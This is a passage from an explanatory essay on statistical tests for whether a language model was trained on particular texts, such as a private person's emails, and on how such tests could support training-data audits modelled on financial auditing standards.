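An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues suggest. One problem is that the final version is usually more polished. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the problem that publishing a text changes other texts. If J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, she could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer who removes every excerpt of the books would still train on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The model would then predict the published book better than the Leo Osborne version, even though its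 training data contained no page of the book. For a fair comparison, one would have to replace Harry with Leo everywhere on the web, undo the books' influence on popular culture, and train the model again.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof, such as a canary planted before publication or a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. They object to tests on ordinary text that nobody prepared in advance.

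### What changes for private messages

Ana's later emails may differ from the suspect one as much as news articles do, because she has a new job and a new phone, and perhaps her grandfather has died. Emails from the weeks around the cutoff would be a closer match, but the relevant date is the day somebody copied her mailbox, which could be years before the developer's official cutoff.

The comparison with drafts looks more promising for a private email than for a novel, because nobody writes reviews or fan fiction about Ana's emails. She could compare her sentence with versions in which the key is inside the piano or the teapot. I expect this to reduce the Leo Osborne problem but not eliminate it. If Grandad played the tuba for 40 years, the family's other emails will mention it, and a model trained on those might assign "tuba" a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on this sentence.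 Unsent drafts carry a further risk, because many mail services store them on the same servers as sent mail.

Copies are the larger difficulty. Ana's brother quotes her email in his reply and forwards it to a cousin, and backups keep all three messages. Suppose the developer excluded Ana's mailbox at her request but trained on her brother's. Deleting her copy, as in the coin flip, would then leave the sentence in the data, and a test could rightly detect it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts near-duplicates as members because the model has seen the content whichever copy it came from. But it would be wrong to conclude from the result that the developer had used Ana's mailbox. An accuser therefore has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about the words, a particular file, or how the developer got the text.

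Comparison texts can also contain copied passages. Cooper and colleagues compared an older Hunger Games novel with a recent one that served as the text not used in training. They found that the recent novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was no doubt in the training data. If Ana's later emails quote her earlier ones, they too may contain text from the training data. This contamination raises the threshold, so it leads to missed members, not false accusations.

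### Dataset inference

Ana has thousands of emails, and weak evidence from each might add up. Dataset inference pools the evidence from many texts to ask whether a developer used a collection. The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

1. Ana gives a neutral party the emails she suspects the developer used, along with similar emails that the developer cannot have seen. The neutral party splits both sets in half.
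2. On the first halves, the neutral party computes 52 membership scores per email and fits a linear model that tells the two sets apart. This reveals which scores are informative for this kind of text.
3. The linear model then turns each email in the second halves into a single number.
4. A t-test compares the two averages. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had used neither set.

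Maini and colleagues tried this on the 20 collections that make up the Pile, with up to 1,000 texts in each set and a Pythia model of 12 billion weights. The p-value was 0.01 or less for every collection the model had trained on. When the model had trained on neither set, the lowest p-value was 0.58, above their threshold of 0.1. For more than half of the collections, about 100 texts were enough. The results are somewhat sensitive to how outliers are handled, however. Other methods gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 for unused books and patents, so the analyst should fix every such choice before looking at the result.

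Pooling works because the random errors of individual texts tend to cancel. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.990 for averages of 20. With the ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. Reaching the same detection rate took 87 pairs with a published checkpoint from before the mid-training stage, which an outsider could realistically get.

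Using more texts also makes any other difference between the two sets easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data with unused posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly reported that the papers had been in the training data. The model had trained on other arXiv papers, which made unseen ones more predictable too. This raised their average log probability per token by 0.042, while inserting a paper added only about 0.023. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on a million strangers' emails, a test comparing Ana's unused emails with, for example, her essays could wrongly report that her emails had been used.

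Even splitting one person's writing at random may not prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts for comparison. All five versions of the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives to differences in topic between posts. I suspect the t-test is also partly responsible, because it treats 25 passages from one post as independent evidence even though they share a subject and vocabulary. Emails from the same thread would have this problem too.

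They address this by generating the comparison texts. They train a second language model to continue snippets of the author's writing and compare its continuations with the real ones. Because generated text differs from human text, they train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the words, while the other also uses the membership scores from the tested model. If adding the scores improves accuracy, the tested model was probably trained on the real text.

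This worked on the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for used posts and 0.13 for unused ones. It also worked on the Enron emails, a public archive of messages by employees of the collapsed energy company, with a p-value below 0.001 for used emails and of 0.99 for unused ones. Of the texts in these experiments, the Enron emails are the most similar to Ana's mailbox.

For four of the 16 Pile collections in the trial, unused text gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. The test correctly classified this text as unused at the 0.05 threshold that Zhao and colleagues use, but would have wrongly classified it as used at the original method's threshold of 0.1. The remedy also needs thousands of snippets. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried it on smaller collections, the size of typical AI benchmarks, where it gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly every collection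 that the developer had used.

### Limiting the share of false accusations

At best, dataset inference can show that a developer used some of Ana's emails. To learn which ones, she needs a method that identifies individual texts and limits how many of those identifications are wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposed early versions. Niu, Ge and Huang, who also estimated word probabilities by sampling from commercial chatbots, published the fullest version so far in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* on 20 November 2026.

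They first combine several membership scores into one, using texts whose status they already know. They then give each suspect text a p-value by ranking it among comparison texts known to be unused:

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (number of comparison texts + 1)

If one of 99 comparison emails scores as high as Ana's, then p = 2/100 = 0.02. With 99 comparison emails, p cannot be lower than 0.01, however extreme her email's score is, so strong claims need many comparison texts.

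Niu and colleagues add a step for long documents, because the evidence may be in only one or two passages. They compute a p-value for each passage, convert it with the formula cot(πp), and average the results. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.25 becomes 1, and 0.01 becomes about 32, so one revealing paragraph can dominate the score of a long diary entry. Averaging the p-values directly would dilute that paragraph's effect. They then get the entry's final p-value by ranking its score among the scores of unused documents.

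The last step is deciding which texts to name. Suppose Ana tests five emails, gets p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and will accept an average error rate of 10% among the texts she names. She uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many tests at once. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.02 (one fifth of 10%), the next with 0.04 (two fifths), and so on up to 0.10. Only the first two p-values are below their thresholds, so Ana names the first two emails.

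If exchangeability holds, Niu and colleagues prove that the expected share of unused texts among those named is at most 10%. They also prove what happens when it holds only approximately:

expected share of false names ≤ chosen limit + δ

δ (delta) measures the departure from exchangeability. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the actual scores and an ideal, exchangeable set of scores. If Ana chooses a limit of 10% and δ is 5%, at most 15% of the names will be false on average. The departure can also raise the false positive rate for a single text or a whole collection by at most δ.

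This is the best reply I know of to Zhang and colleagues' objection that the comparison texts might be wrong, because it states how much error a given mismatch can cause. Ana still has two problems. She can't measure δ without knowing how her emails would have scored if the developer hadn't used them, which she doesn't know. δ also covers all the scores jointly, so small mismatches can accumulate. Suppose one in 100 unused emails has a quirk that pushes its score above anything in the comparison set. For one email, δ is about 1%. For 100 independent emails it can reach 63%, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing, even if the actual error is much smaller.

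The guarantee also differs slightly from what the coin flip provides. It averages over unused texts while holding the model fixed, so it limits how often an auditor wrongly identifies unused texts as training data in the long run. Cooper and colleagues, whose own test has the same structure, point out that for one fixed document there is no such population to average over, so there is no false positive rate to certify.

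In the experiments the limit mostly held:

| Texts | Model and training | Used texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | Used texts named with a 10% limit on false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | Pythia-6.9B, pre-training | 15.6% | 11–13% when every tested paper was used |
| Synthetic articles (Cosmopedia) | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | Less than a third |
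| Medical questions and answers (HealthCareMagic) | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | About 75% when half the tested records were used |

The share of false identifications stayed below 10% in all of the main trials. The results were strong on the medical records, the most personal of these texts, but those results come from fine-tuning, where the tester could also query the model from before fine-tuning. On the arXiv papers, a separate test for the whole collection detected use in every sample of 100 papers when half were members, but the naming procedure identified fewer than 10% of those members.

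The limit failed when Niu and colleagues deliberately skewed the comparison texts. When the comparison records included too many long answers and only 10% of the tested records had been used, the share of false names rose above 10%. Answer length is easy to check, but Ana would also have to consider dates, topics, and who was writing to whom.

The method also requires token probabilities, texts known to be unused, and some texts known to be used. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer could supply the labels, which is a problem if the developer is the one under suspicion. They also mention using newly written texts as non-members and old Wikipedia articles as members, but the two groups would then differ in date, the same flaw that undermined WikiMIA.

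### Close relatives of a training text

An average false positive rate can hide groups of texts for which the rate is much higher. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) tests this on image classifiers. It describes a hypothetical trial in which an investigator presents a list of images that a company supposedly trained on and shows that the test has a tiny false positive rate. The company responds by finding unused images that closely resemble the listed ones, and the test flags many of those too.

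One test on a classifier of everyday objects had a false positive rate of 0.003% on the investigator's data and roughly 5% on the lookalikes, more than 1,800 times as high. Across the other tests and models, the rate on lookalikes was between 1.3 and about 385 times as high. The smallest increase was for a test that already wrongly flagged 68% of the investigator's unused images. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can recognize a kind of image that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which image of that kind it saw. They compare this with firearm matching, where the false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% once researchers stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the candidates.

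Image classifiers differ greatly from chatbots, so I would not apply the exact multiples to them. But Banaei and colleagues found a related unevenness in a language model. When they used a single threshold for all documents, unused arXiv papers largely determined it because they had the highest scores. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, raised the share of used StackExchange posts that the test caught to 52%. The share for full arXiv papers was 5.5%. A single threshold with an overall rate of 1% therefore produced too many false alarms for some kinds of text and was stricter than necessary for others. Ana needs the false-alarm rate for unused emails by her relatives about Grandad, keys and brass instruments, and she is unlikely to have enough of these emails to measure it.

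### When few of the tested texts were used

Suppose all these difficulties were solved and the false positive rate really was 1%. What a positive result means would still depend on how likely it was beforehand that the developer had used the text. Take 100,000 emails, of which a developer used 200, or 0.2%. At the detection rate of 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured with their ideal reference, the numbers are:

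- used emails flagged: 200 × 3.8% ≈ 8
- unused emails flagged: 99,800 × 1% = 998

More than 99 of every 100 accusations would be false. Even if the test detected all 200 used emails, there would still be 998 false accusations, or about five for every correct one. At the 3.8% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 13,000 for half of the accusations to be right. Ana would need at least 13,000 comparison emails to demonstrate that rate by ranking.

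When few of the tested texts are members of the training data, limiting the share of false identifications means identifying very few texts. Banaei and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit on that share. Their basic score identified no documents, even when half of those tested were members. A refined version identified about 54 of 4,832 members in that case, and essentially none when members made up 5% or less of the documents tested.

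The same arithmetic favors an accuser who has other evidence. If a leaked contract showed that Ana's mail provider had sold the developer half of its users' mailboxes, the probability that hers was among them would be 50% before any test. A positive result from the same weak test would raise it to 79%, but the contract would account for most of that figure.

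## Which tests have an error rate that can be proved?

Ana cannot find out how her email would have scored on a model trained without it, so she cannot state the false positive rate of an ordinary membership test. If she adds something random to her emails before anyone collects them, she knows the odds of her own random draw, and those odds limit the chance of a false accusation.

### The rank test

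Suppose Ana has a computer generate 1,000 different random strings, draws one by lottery, and puts it in her email signature. She keeps the other 999 to herself. When the developer releases a model, she computes its loss on all 1,000 strings and makes an accusation only if hers is among the ten with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model never saw her string, the chance of an accusation is at most 1%. In general:

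false positive rate ≤ k / number of candidate strings

Here k is the number of top places that count as a positive result. The proof is short:

1. Take any model trained without Ana's string and rank the 1,000 candidates on it. At most k of them can be in the top k.
2. The lottery had no effect on this model, so each candidate had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being Ana's. The chance that hers is in the top k is therefore at most k/1,000.
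3. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models the developer might have trained.

The bound also holds if the model behaves oddly on one candidate, since Ana has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that candidate. But the bound applies to each test separately, so if many people test the same developer, some may accuse it falsely.

The proof requires the draw to be random. Ana can't treat "tuba" as her string and "piano" and "teapot" as the unused candidates, because she wrote "tuba" for a reason. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured the effect of such choices using sentences from classic novels and copies with one word swapped for a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". The model predicted the original better in over 90% of pairs, making its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. The gap was about the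 same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so it came from the novelist's choice of words rather than from memorization.

The proof also requires that the string influenced nothing else in the training data. People are unlikely to write about a meaningless string in a signature or in the hidden code of a web page. Copies are still a problem, because Ana's brother may quote her signature in his replies, and the test can't show whether the string came from his mailbox or hers.

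### How often a string has to appear

Whether the test finds a string that is in the data depends largely on how often the string occurs there. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, trained small language models on documents with a random string at the end. The models' loss on the string fell as more documents carried it, though going beyond 200 documents made little difference. Longer strings were easier to detect because the scores of the unused candidates varied less.

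They then looked for similar strings in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Its training data included forum posts containing hashes, which are random-looking codes that a program computes from a file. At a false positive rate of 5%, detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences. Some of the 128-character hashes were detectable after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. Two hashes that occurred many times within a single document gave weak results, so Ana should spread her string over many emails.

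A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted machine-generated passages into books that formed part of the training data for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Traps repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75, and less predictable text was easier to detect. Meeus and colleagues didn't use a rank test, but one could be used if the trap were drawn at random from a batch.

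Differences in training data size help reconcile the two results. BLOOM's training data had 341 billion tokens, so 90 occurrences is about one per 4 billion tokens. The model with the traps trained on 3 trillion tokens, including two passes over each trap, so 100 repeats is one per 15 billion tokens and 1,000 repeats is one per 1.5 billion. Wei and colleagues also found that strings became easier to detect as the model grew and harder to detect as the training data grew. *Hubble* (2025) set out to measure this dilution with models of 1 and 8 billion weights, each size trained on both 100 and 500 billion tokens.

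At BLOOM's rate, Ana's string would need to appear nearly 5,000 times in the training data of a model trained on 18 trillion tokens. This is a crude extrapolation from one model, but it suggests that Ana would have to send emails for years, even if relatives added some copies by quoting her signature.

Repeating an ordinary sentence would help her even less. Nik Khah counted the exact copies of sentences from novels in the training data of OLMo 2 and tested the version with 1 billion weights. The AUC did not improve with more copies. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, did clearly better, at 0.83. A random string has an advantage because a model has almost no way to learn to predict it except by training on it.

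Researchers disagree about how many planted strings would survive when developers clean their data. Wei and colleagues assume that cleaning does not remove the strings, and Meeus and colleagues argue that removing every repeated passage requires too many resources. A filter that deletes email signatures would need few, however, and would remove every copy of Ana's string. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting many slightly different versions of a string, which a filter for exact repeats would not match.

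### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the randomness through the text. In the best-known kind, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and a language model rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on the result picks up some of that preference. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the key serves the same purpose as the random string, and an auditor can detect the watermark even if only 5% of the training text carries it.

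Five percent of a training set is a huge share for one person's emails. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), whether detection succeeds depends on factors including this share, the strength of the watermark and the size of the model. The paper's more sensitive procedure feeds the watermarked text to the model and checks which word it predicts at each point. This requires access to the model's weights. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure for closed models that scores only the text they generate.

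In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) designed a watermark to be detected in text that a model generates. They drew 250 secret pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 lightly edit 1,000 exam questions so that the two words of a pair occurred in the same question more often. They fine-tuned models on the edited questions, had each model write 20,000 new questions, and checked whether the words in the secret pairs appeared together more often than those in other pairs. Because they drew the pairs at random, they could prove a limit on the false positive rate that holds for any model.

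The test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% limit, compared with 36 for TRACE, which also needs only generated text, and 10 for a green-list watermark. The test has not been shown to work for pre-training. To use it, Ana would have to let a language model edit her letters to her brother, and if the model were commercial, she would be giving them to the kind of company she is worried about.

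The same experiments also tested STAMP, which compares a model's perplexity on a published text with its perplexity on private rewordings. On models that had never seen the published text, STAMP's false positive rate could exceed the stated level. STAMP gets its p-value from a t-test, which requires assumptions about the scores that a rank test does not.

Ana can avoid rewording anything by using invisible characters, which computers store but don't display. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) split a random sequence of these characters into a cue and a reply and scatter them through alternate chunks of a document. They test a model by prompting it with a chunk that contains the cue and looking for the reply in the output. They repeat this with marks that the author drew at random but never used,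 then rank the results. The false positive rate is again at most k divided by the number of candidates.

An accuser could cheat by testing all the candidate marks first and then claiming to have planted the one with the strongest result. To prevent this, Li and colleagues record a cryptographic commitment when the author chooses a mark. The commitment fixes the choice without revealing it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on personal blog posts, poems and news articles, using two models with 7 billion weights each. With only 40 marked documents, 4% of the total, the test detected 96.7% of the cases in which the marks had been used, with no false positives. The marks also survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including those used for the Pile and other well-known collections. But these results apply only to fine-tuning, and the researchers did not consider deliberate removal. A developer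 could delete the invisible characters with a line or two of code.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) also proposes imperceptible canaries with a controlled false positive rate, intended for use in court cases.

### Randomness that is already there

All of these methods must be set up before a developer collects the emails. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point out that many documents already contain random strings, such as hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone who knows how a program generates such strings can produce more of the same kind to use as the unused candidates.

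For each identifier in a suspect collection, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives. They combined several membership scores to rank the real identifier among the alternatives, then checked whether the ranks of 100 identifiers were spread evenly, as they should be if the model had not trained on the collection. They tested three Pythia models and OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2. For all 31 combinations of a model and a collection it had trained on, the p-value was 0.0031 or less. For the seven combinations where the model had not trained on the collection, it ranged from 0.066 to 0.96. Their threshold of 0.01 therefore classified all 38 combinations correctly.

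The result for the StackExchange posts is puzzling. None of the six scores reported for the largest Pythia model separated real identifiers from generated ones (AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51), yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The combined test may pick up a pattern that no single score reveals, but a replication would be useful.

The alternatives must also match the originals exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately mismatched details such as capitalization, the test produced false positives. A hash of a popular file may also occur on thousands of pages, in which case finding it in a model proves little about any one page.

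Ana's mailbox probably contains many suitable strings, such as tracking links and meeting links. Many of them exist nowhere else, which is an advantage over the hash of a popular file. But she would have to work out how each company generates them. A developer that strips personal data might also remove them, though Dolma, the heavily filtered collection behind OLMo-7B, still contained tens of thousands of identifiers. The test also needs token probabilities, so in practice it works on open models.

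An older test used the order of items instead of their content. According to Wei and colleagues, Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) assumed that the makers of a dataset had shuffled it before publication, and checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the published order than to other random orders. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so even a short list provides plenty of orders to compare. But Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang note that the signal disappears if the developer shuffles the items again before training. The proof wouldn't cover Ana's emails anyway, because they are in order of date, not in a random order.

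### Two versions of every message

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes a way to give any membership test a false positive rate that the user can set. Ana would write two versions of each message, flip a coin to choose which one to send, and keep the other. Later she would run any membership test on both versions and count how often the sent one scores higher. If the developer used none of her messages, the sent version has a 50% chance of scoring higher in each comparison. This is the rank test with two candidates, repeated many times.

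With 100 messages, the sent version would win 59 or more comparisons by luck about 4% of the time, so 59 wins would be enough for a 5% limit. A 1% limit would require 63. These limits hold even with a poor membership test, which only makes the sent versions win less often when the developer did use them.

Each comparison costs money, so Ana might want to stop as soon as the count looks convincing. Doing so would normally raise the false positive rate. Huang, Gong and Reiter handle this with confidence intervals that allow for a check after every comparison, and they prove that the total chance of a false accusation stays below the chosen limit.

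They tried the method on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 short texts, of which 1,000 belonged to the person running the test. The texts were film reviews, news items or tweets, and a paraphrasing model wrote the two versions. After one pass through the data, the test detected the use of the person's texts in all 20 runs at a 5% limit. Before fine-tuning, it detected nothing in 20 runs.

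They also tried to defeat their own method on image classifiers by adding noise during training to limit memorization. When the tester had the least information, this cut detection to 2 runs in 20, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 64%, a loss few developers would want to accept.

People may repeat a paraphrase because, unlike a random string, it has a meaning. If Ana publishes one of two versions of a blog post and other sites quote it, her coin flip has influenced the rest of the data, which violates the second condition of the proof. Private messages carry less of this risk, though replies and forwards can still repeat them.

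### Long passages, word for word

If a chatbot continues the opening of Ana's diary with the next three sentences exactly as she wrote them, few people would ask for a p-value. Zhang and colleagues try to explain why such evidence is convincing. They treat it as a rank test in which the candidates are all the plausible ways to continue the prompt:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

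If each of 50 tokens could plausibly have been one of just two, there would be 2⁵⁰ continuations, about a quadrillion. Even after 1,000 prompts, the chance of producing the real passage by luck would be about one in a trillion.

However, the formula assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely beforehand. Nobody drew the diary at random from a list of continuations, and nobody can count how many there are. After "1 2 3 4", only one continuation is plausible, and a prompt that contains the passage lets the model copy it. As a rule of thumb, researchers therefore use a long, unpredictable passage and a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues know of no false positives from studies that did so. The error rate is very probably tiny, but this conclusion rests on plausibility rather than a calculation.

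The method requires no preparation and needs only the text a model generates, but models seldom reproduce a text they saw only a few times. Ana's eight-word email is also too short for the argument to be very strong, since a model might produce "inside the tuba" by chance if she tries enough prompts.

### What a private person could use

| Test | Must the person act before collection? | Does it survive filtering and deduplication? | Does generated text suffice? |
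|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings and traps | Yes | Uncertain; a filter for odd strings or repeated lines would remove them | No |
| Word-pair watermark | Yes | It survived light editing | Yes |
| Invisible characters | Yes | They survived standard cleaning, but deliberate removal is easy | Yes |
| Natural identifiers | No | Many do | No |
| Two versions of each message | Yes | Probably, if the wording stays intact | No, for the language-model test |
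| Word-for-word reproduction | No | Deduplication makes it less likely | Yes |
| Order of a dataset | Yes, by shuffling it | No, if the developer reshuffles | No |

A blogger who suspects that a company will fine-tune a chatbot on their posts could reasonably try adding invisible characters to them. For emails that a developer already has, the only tests left are those that use natural identifiers or word-for-word reproduction.

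Every proven limit here applies to false accusations, and none applies to misses. The traps that Meeus and colleagues repeated 100 times were in the training data, and the tests failed to find them. Li and colleagues do give a formula for the chance of missing a marked collection:

chance of a miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of independent prompts and p is the chance that one prompt produces the hidden reply. If p is 2%, 200 prompts have a less than 2% chance of missing a collection that was used in training. But Ana can measure p only on a model she knows was trained on such marks. If the developer she suspects has deleted the invisible characters, p is zero and the test will find nothing, however many of her messages the model was trained on.

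## What evidence does a financial auditor need before giving an opinion?

Tests that use planted strings come with a proven limit on the chance of falsely accusing a developer. Financial auditors worry more about the opposite error, approving a statement that is seriously wrong. They have to find evidence that supports management's claims, and they can't approve the accounts if that evidence is weak, whereas weak evidence that a developer used a text only causes the accusation to fail.

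Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Ireland's national audit regulator, IAASA, publishes an Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023).

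The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500 on 5 August and is taking comments until 15 December. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for a final text. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, explains in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) that the new rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, so the present ones should last until about the middle of 2029. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project to revise AS 1105.

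### How sure an auditor has to be

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general duties, the auditor needs reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of assurance, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level". The PCAOB does not express that level as a percentage.

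A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Size is a factor, but the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, on evaluating audit results, says that small misstatements can be material too. A minor illegal payment may lead to a large liability, and a deliberate error may matter whatever its size. By the same reasoning, a single mailbox could be material to a training-data summary. A mailbox containing a million words would make up less than a ten-millionth of a training set of 18 trillion tokens, but if the developer had promised not to use private messages, including it would break that promise.

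The part of audit risk that auditors control is the chance that their own procedures fail to catch a misstatement. If the procedure is a membership test, this chance depends on what the developer has claimed. Suppose the developer lists a dataset and the auditor accepts the entry after a positive result. The auditor goes wrong if the test flags a dataset that the developer never used:

chance of accepting a false entry = false positive rate

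Now suppose the developer denies using private messages and the auditor accepts the denial after a negative result. Here the auditor goes wrong if the test misses messages that the developer did use:

chance of accepting a false denial = 1 − true positive rate

Banaei and colleagues' test with an ideal reference model caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. For a single document, the first chance is therefore 1% and the second is 96.2%. An auditor who relied on this test would catch almost every false entry and accept almost every false denial. (Overall audit risk also depends on how likely the developer was to misstate the matter in the first place.)

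The proven limits for tests that use planted strings cover only the chance that a test wrongly reports that a model was trained on a text. Most email users care about the claim that a developer did not train on their emails, and to support it, an auditor would need a limit on the chance that the test misses text that was used.

### Five claims in one summary

When a company's management publishes accounts, it makes claims that it doesn't spell out. An entry of $2 million for stock implies that the stock exists, that the company owns it, and that it is worth about that much. Auditors call these claims assertions and gather evidence for each. The PCAOB sorts them into five categories, which translate to a training-data summary roughly as follows:

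| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In a training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The assets exist and the recorded sales took place | The developer trained on the sources it lists |
| Completeness | No debt, sale or account is missing | The developer used no source that the summary leaves out |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are right | The size of the data and the mix of sources are right |
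| Rights and obligations | The company holds the rights to its assets, and the debts are its own | The developer had a licence or consent for the data |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify and describe each item properly | The summary puts each source under the right heading and describes it clearly |

The PCAOB lets auditors use categories other than those it lists, provided that the substitutes are sufficient to identify how the accounts might be wrong. Someone checking training data could therefore adapt the list and still serve its purpose.

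Of the audit assertions, rights corresponds least closely to what developers say about their training data. A developer that lists the forums it scraped has not claimed that anyone on them consented. It makes a claim about rights when it says, for example, that a rightsholder licensed some letters or that it used chat logs only from users who had opted in. Claims about amounts are also limited in Europe, where providers select a broad size range and keep the mix of data private.

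Evidence for one assertion doesn't establish another. An auditor who counts 40 tubas in a music shop's storeroom has good evidence that they exist, but not that the shop owns them, since they may be on loan from a manufacturer. Likewise, a positive membership result can't show whether the developer had permission to use the data. Ana knows she never gave permission, but her brother has the same email in his mailbox and may have ticked a box that allowed his provider to share it.

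In principle, a membership test could say something about amounts. If an auditor tests a random selection of texts from a listed dataset, the share that the test flags gives an estimate of the share that the developer used:

share used = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a test with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 3.8% flags 2% of the texts, the estimated share of the dataset that the developer used is (2 − 1) / (3.8 − 1), or 36%. But nobody outside the company knows the true positive rate on a commercial model. If it were 2.5%, the estimate would be 67%. A weak test's true and false positive rates are close together, so a small error in either one changes the estimate a lot.

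Checking presentation mostly doesn't require testing the model. The AI Accountability Lab found vague wording and missing dataset versions by reading the summaries.

### Working from the list, and toward it

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the assertion the auditor is testing. According to the PCAOB, relevance depends partly on whether the auditor designed the procedure to look for overstatement or understatement. ISA 500 illustrates the difference with accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers.

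An auditor who suspects that a company has recorded debts it doesn't owe can start from the recorded debts and look for the invoice behind each one. This doesn't work if the auditor suspects that the company has left debts out, because a missing debt isn't in those records. In that case, the IAASA text suggests starting from payments the company made after the end of the year, unpaid invoices, statements from suppliers, and delivery records that match no invoice. The auditor then checks whether the debt indicated by each of these is in the accounts.

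A training-data summary needs both directions too. To test occurrence, the auditor picks a dataset from the list and looks for evidence that the developer trained on it. To test completeness, the auditor has to begin outside the list:

1. Find a text or collection that the developer could have used and that the summary doesn't name.
2. Look for evidence that the developer trained on it.
3. If there is some, check whether the summary covers it under another heading.

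The third step is easy to forget. Suppose Ana keeps a diary on a small personal website, and a membership test indicates that a model was trained on it. The developer's summary of its training data doesn't name her site, but it does list the web archive Common Crawl. If the archive contains her diary, the test result is consistent with the summary. Ana would have a stronger case against the summary if the test had indicated training on an email that neither she nor anyone else had put online.

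Confirming the occurrence of every listed item does not establish that the list is complete. An auditor could confirm that a developer used all 30 datasets it listed and still not know whether it used a thirty-first.

The second direction is harder to check for training data than for debts. A supplier that is owed money has its own record of the debt and a good reason to report it. Ana has no such record of her email going into a training set. The best argument for using membership tests in an audit is that they are among the few procedures that can start from a text the developer has not mentioned. An auditor still has to decide which texts to test, and how far the results apply to other texts depends on how the tested ones were sampled.

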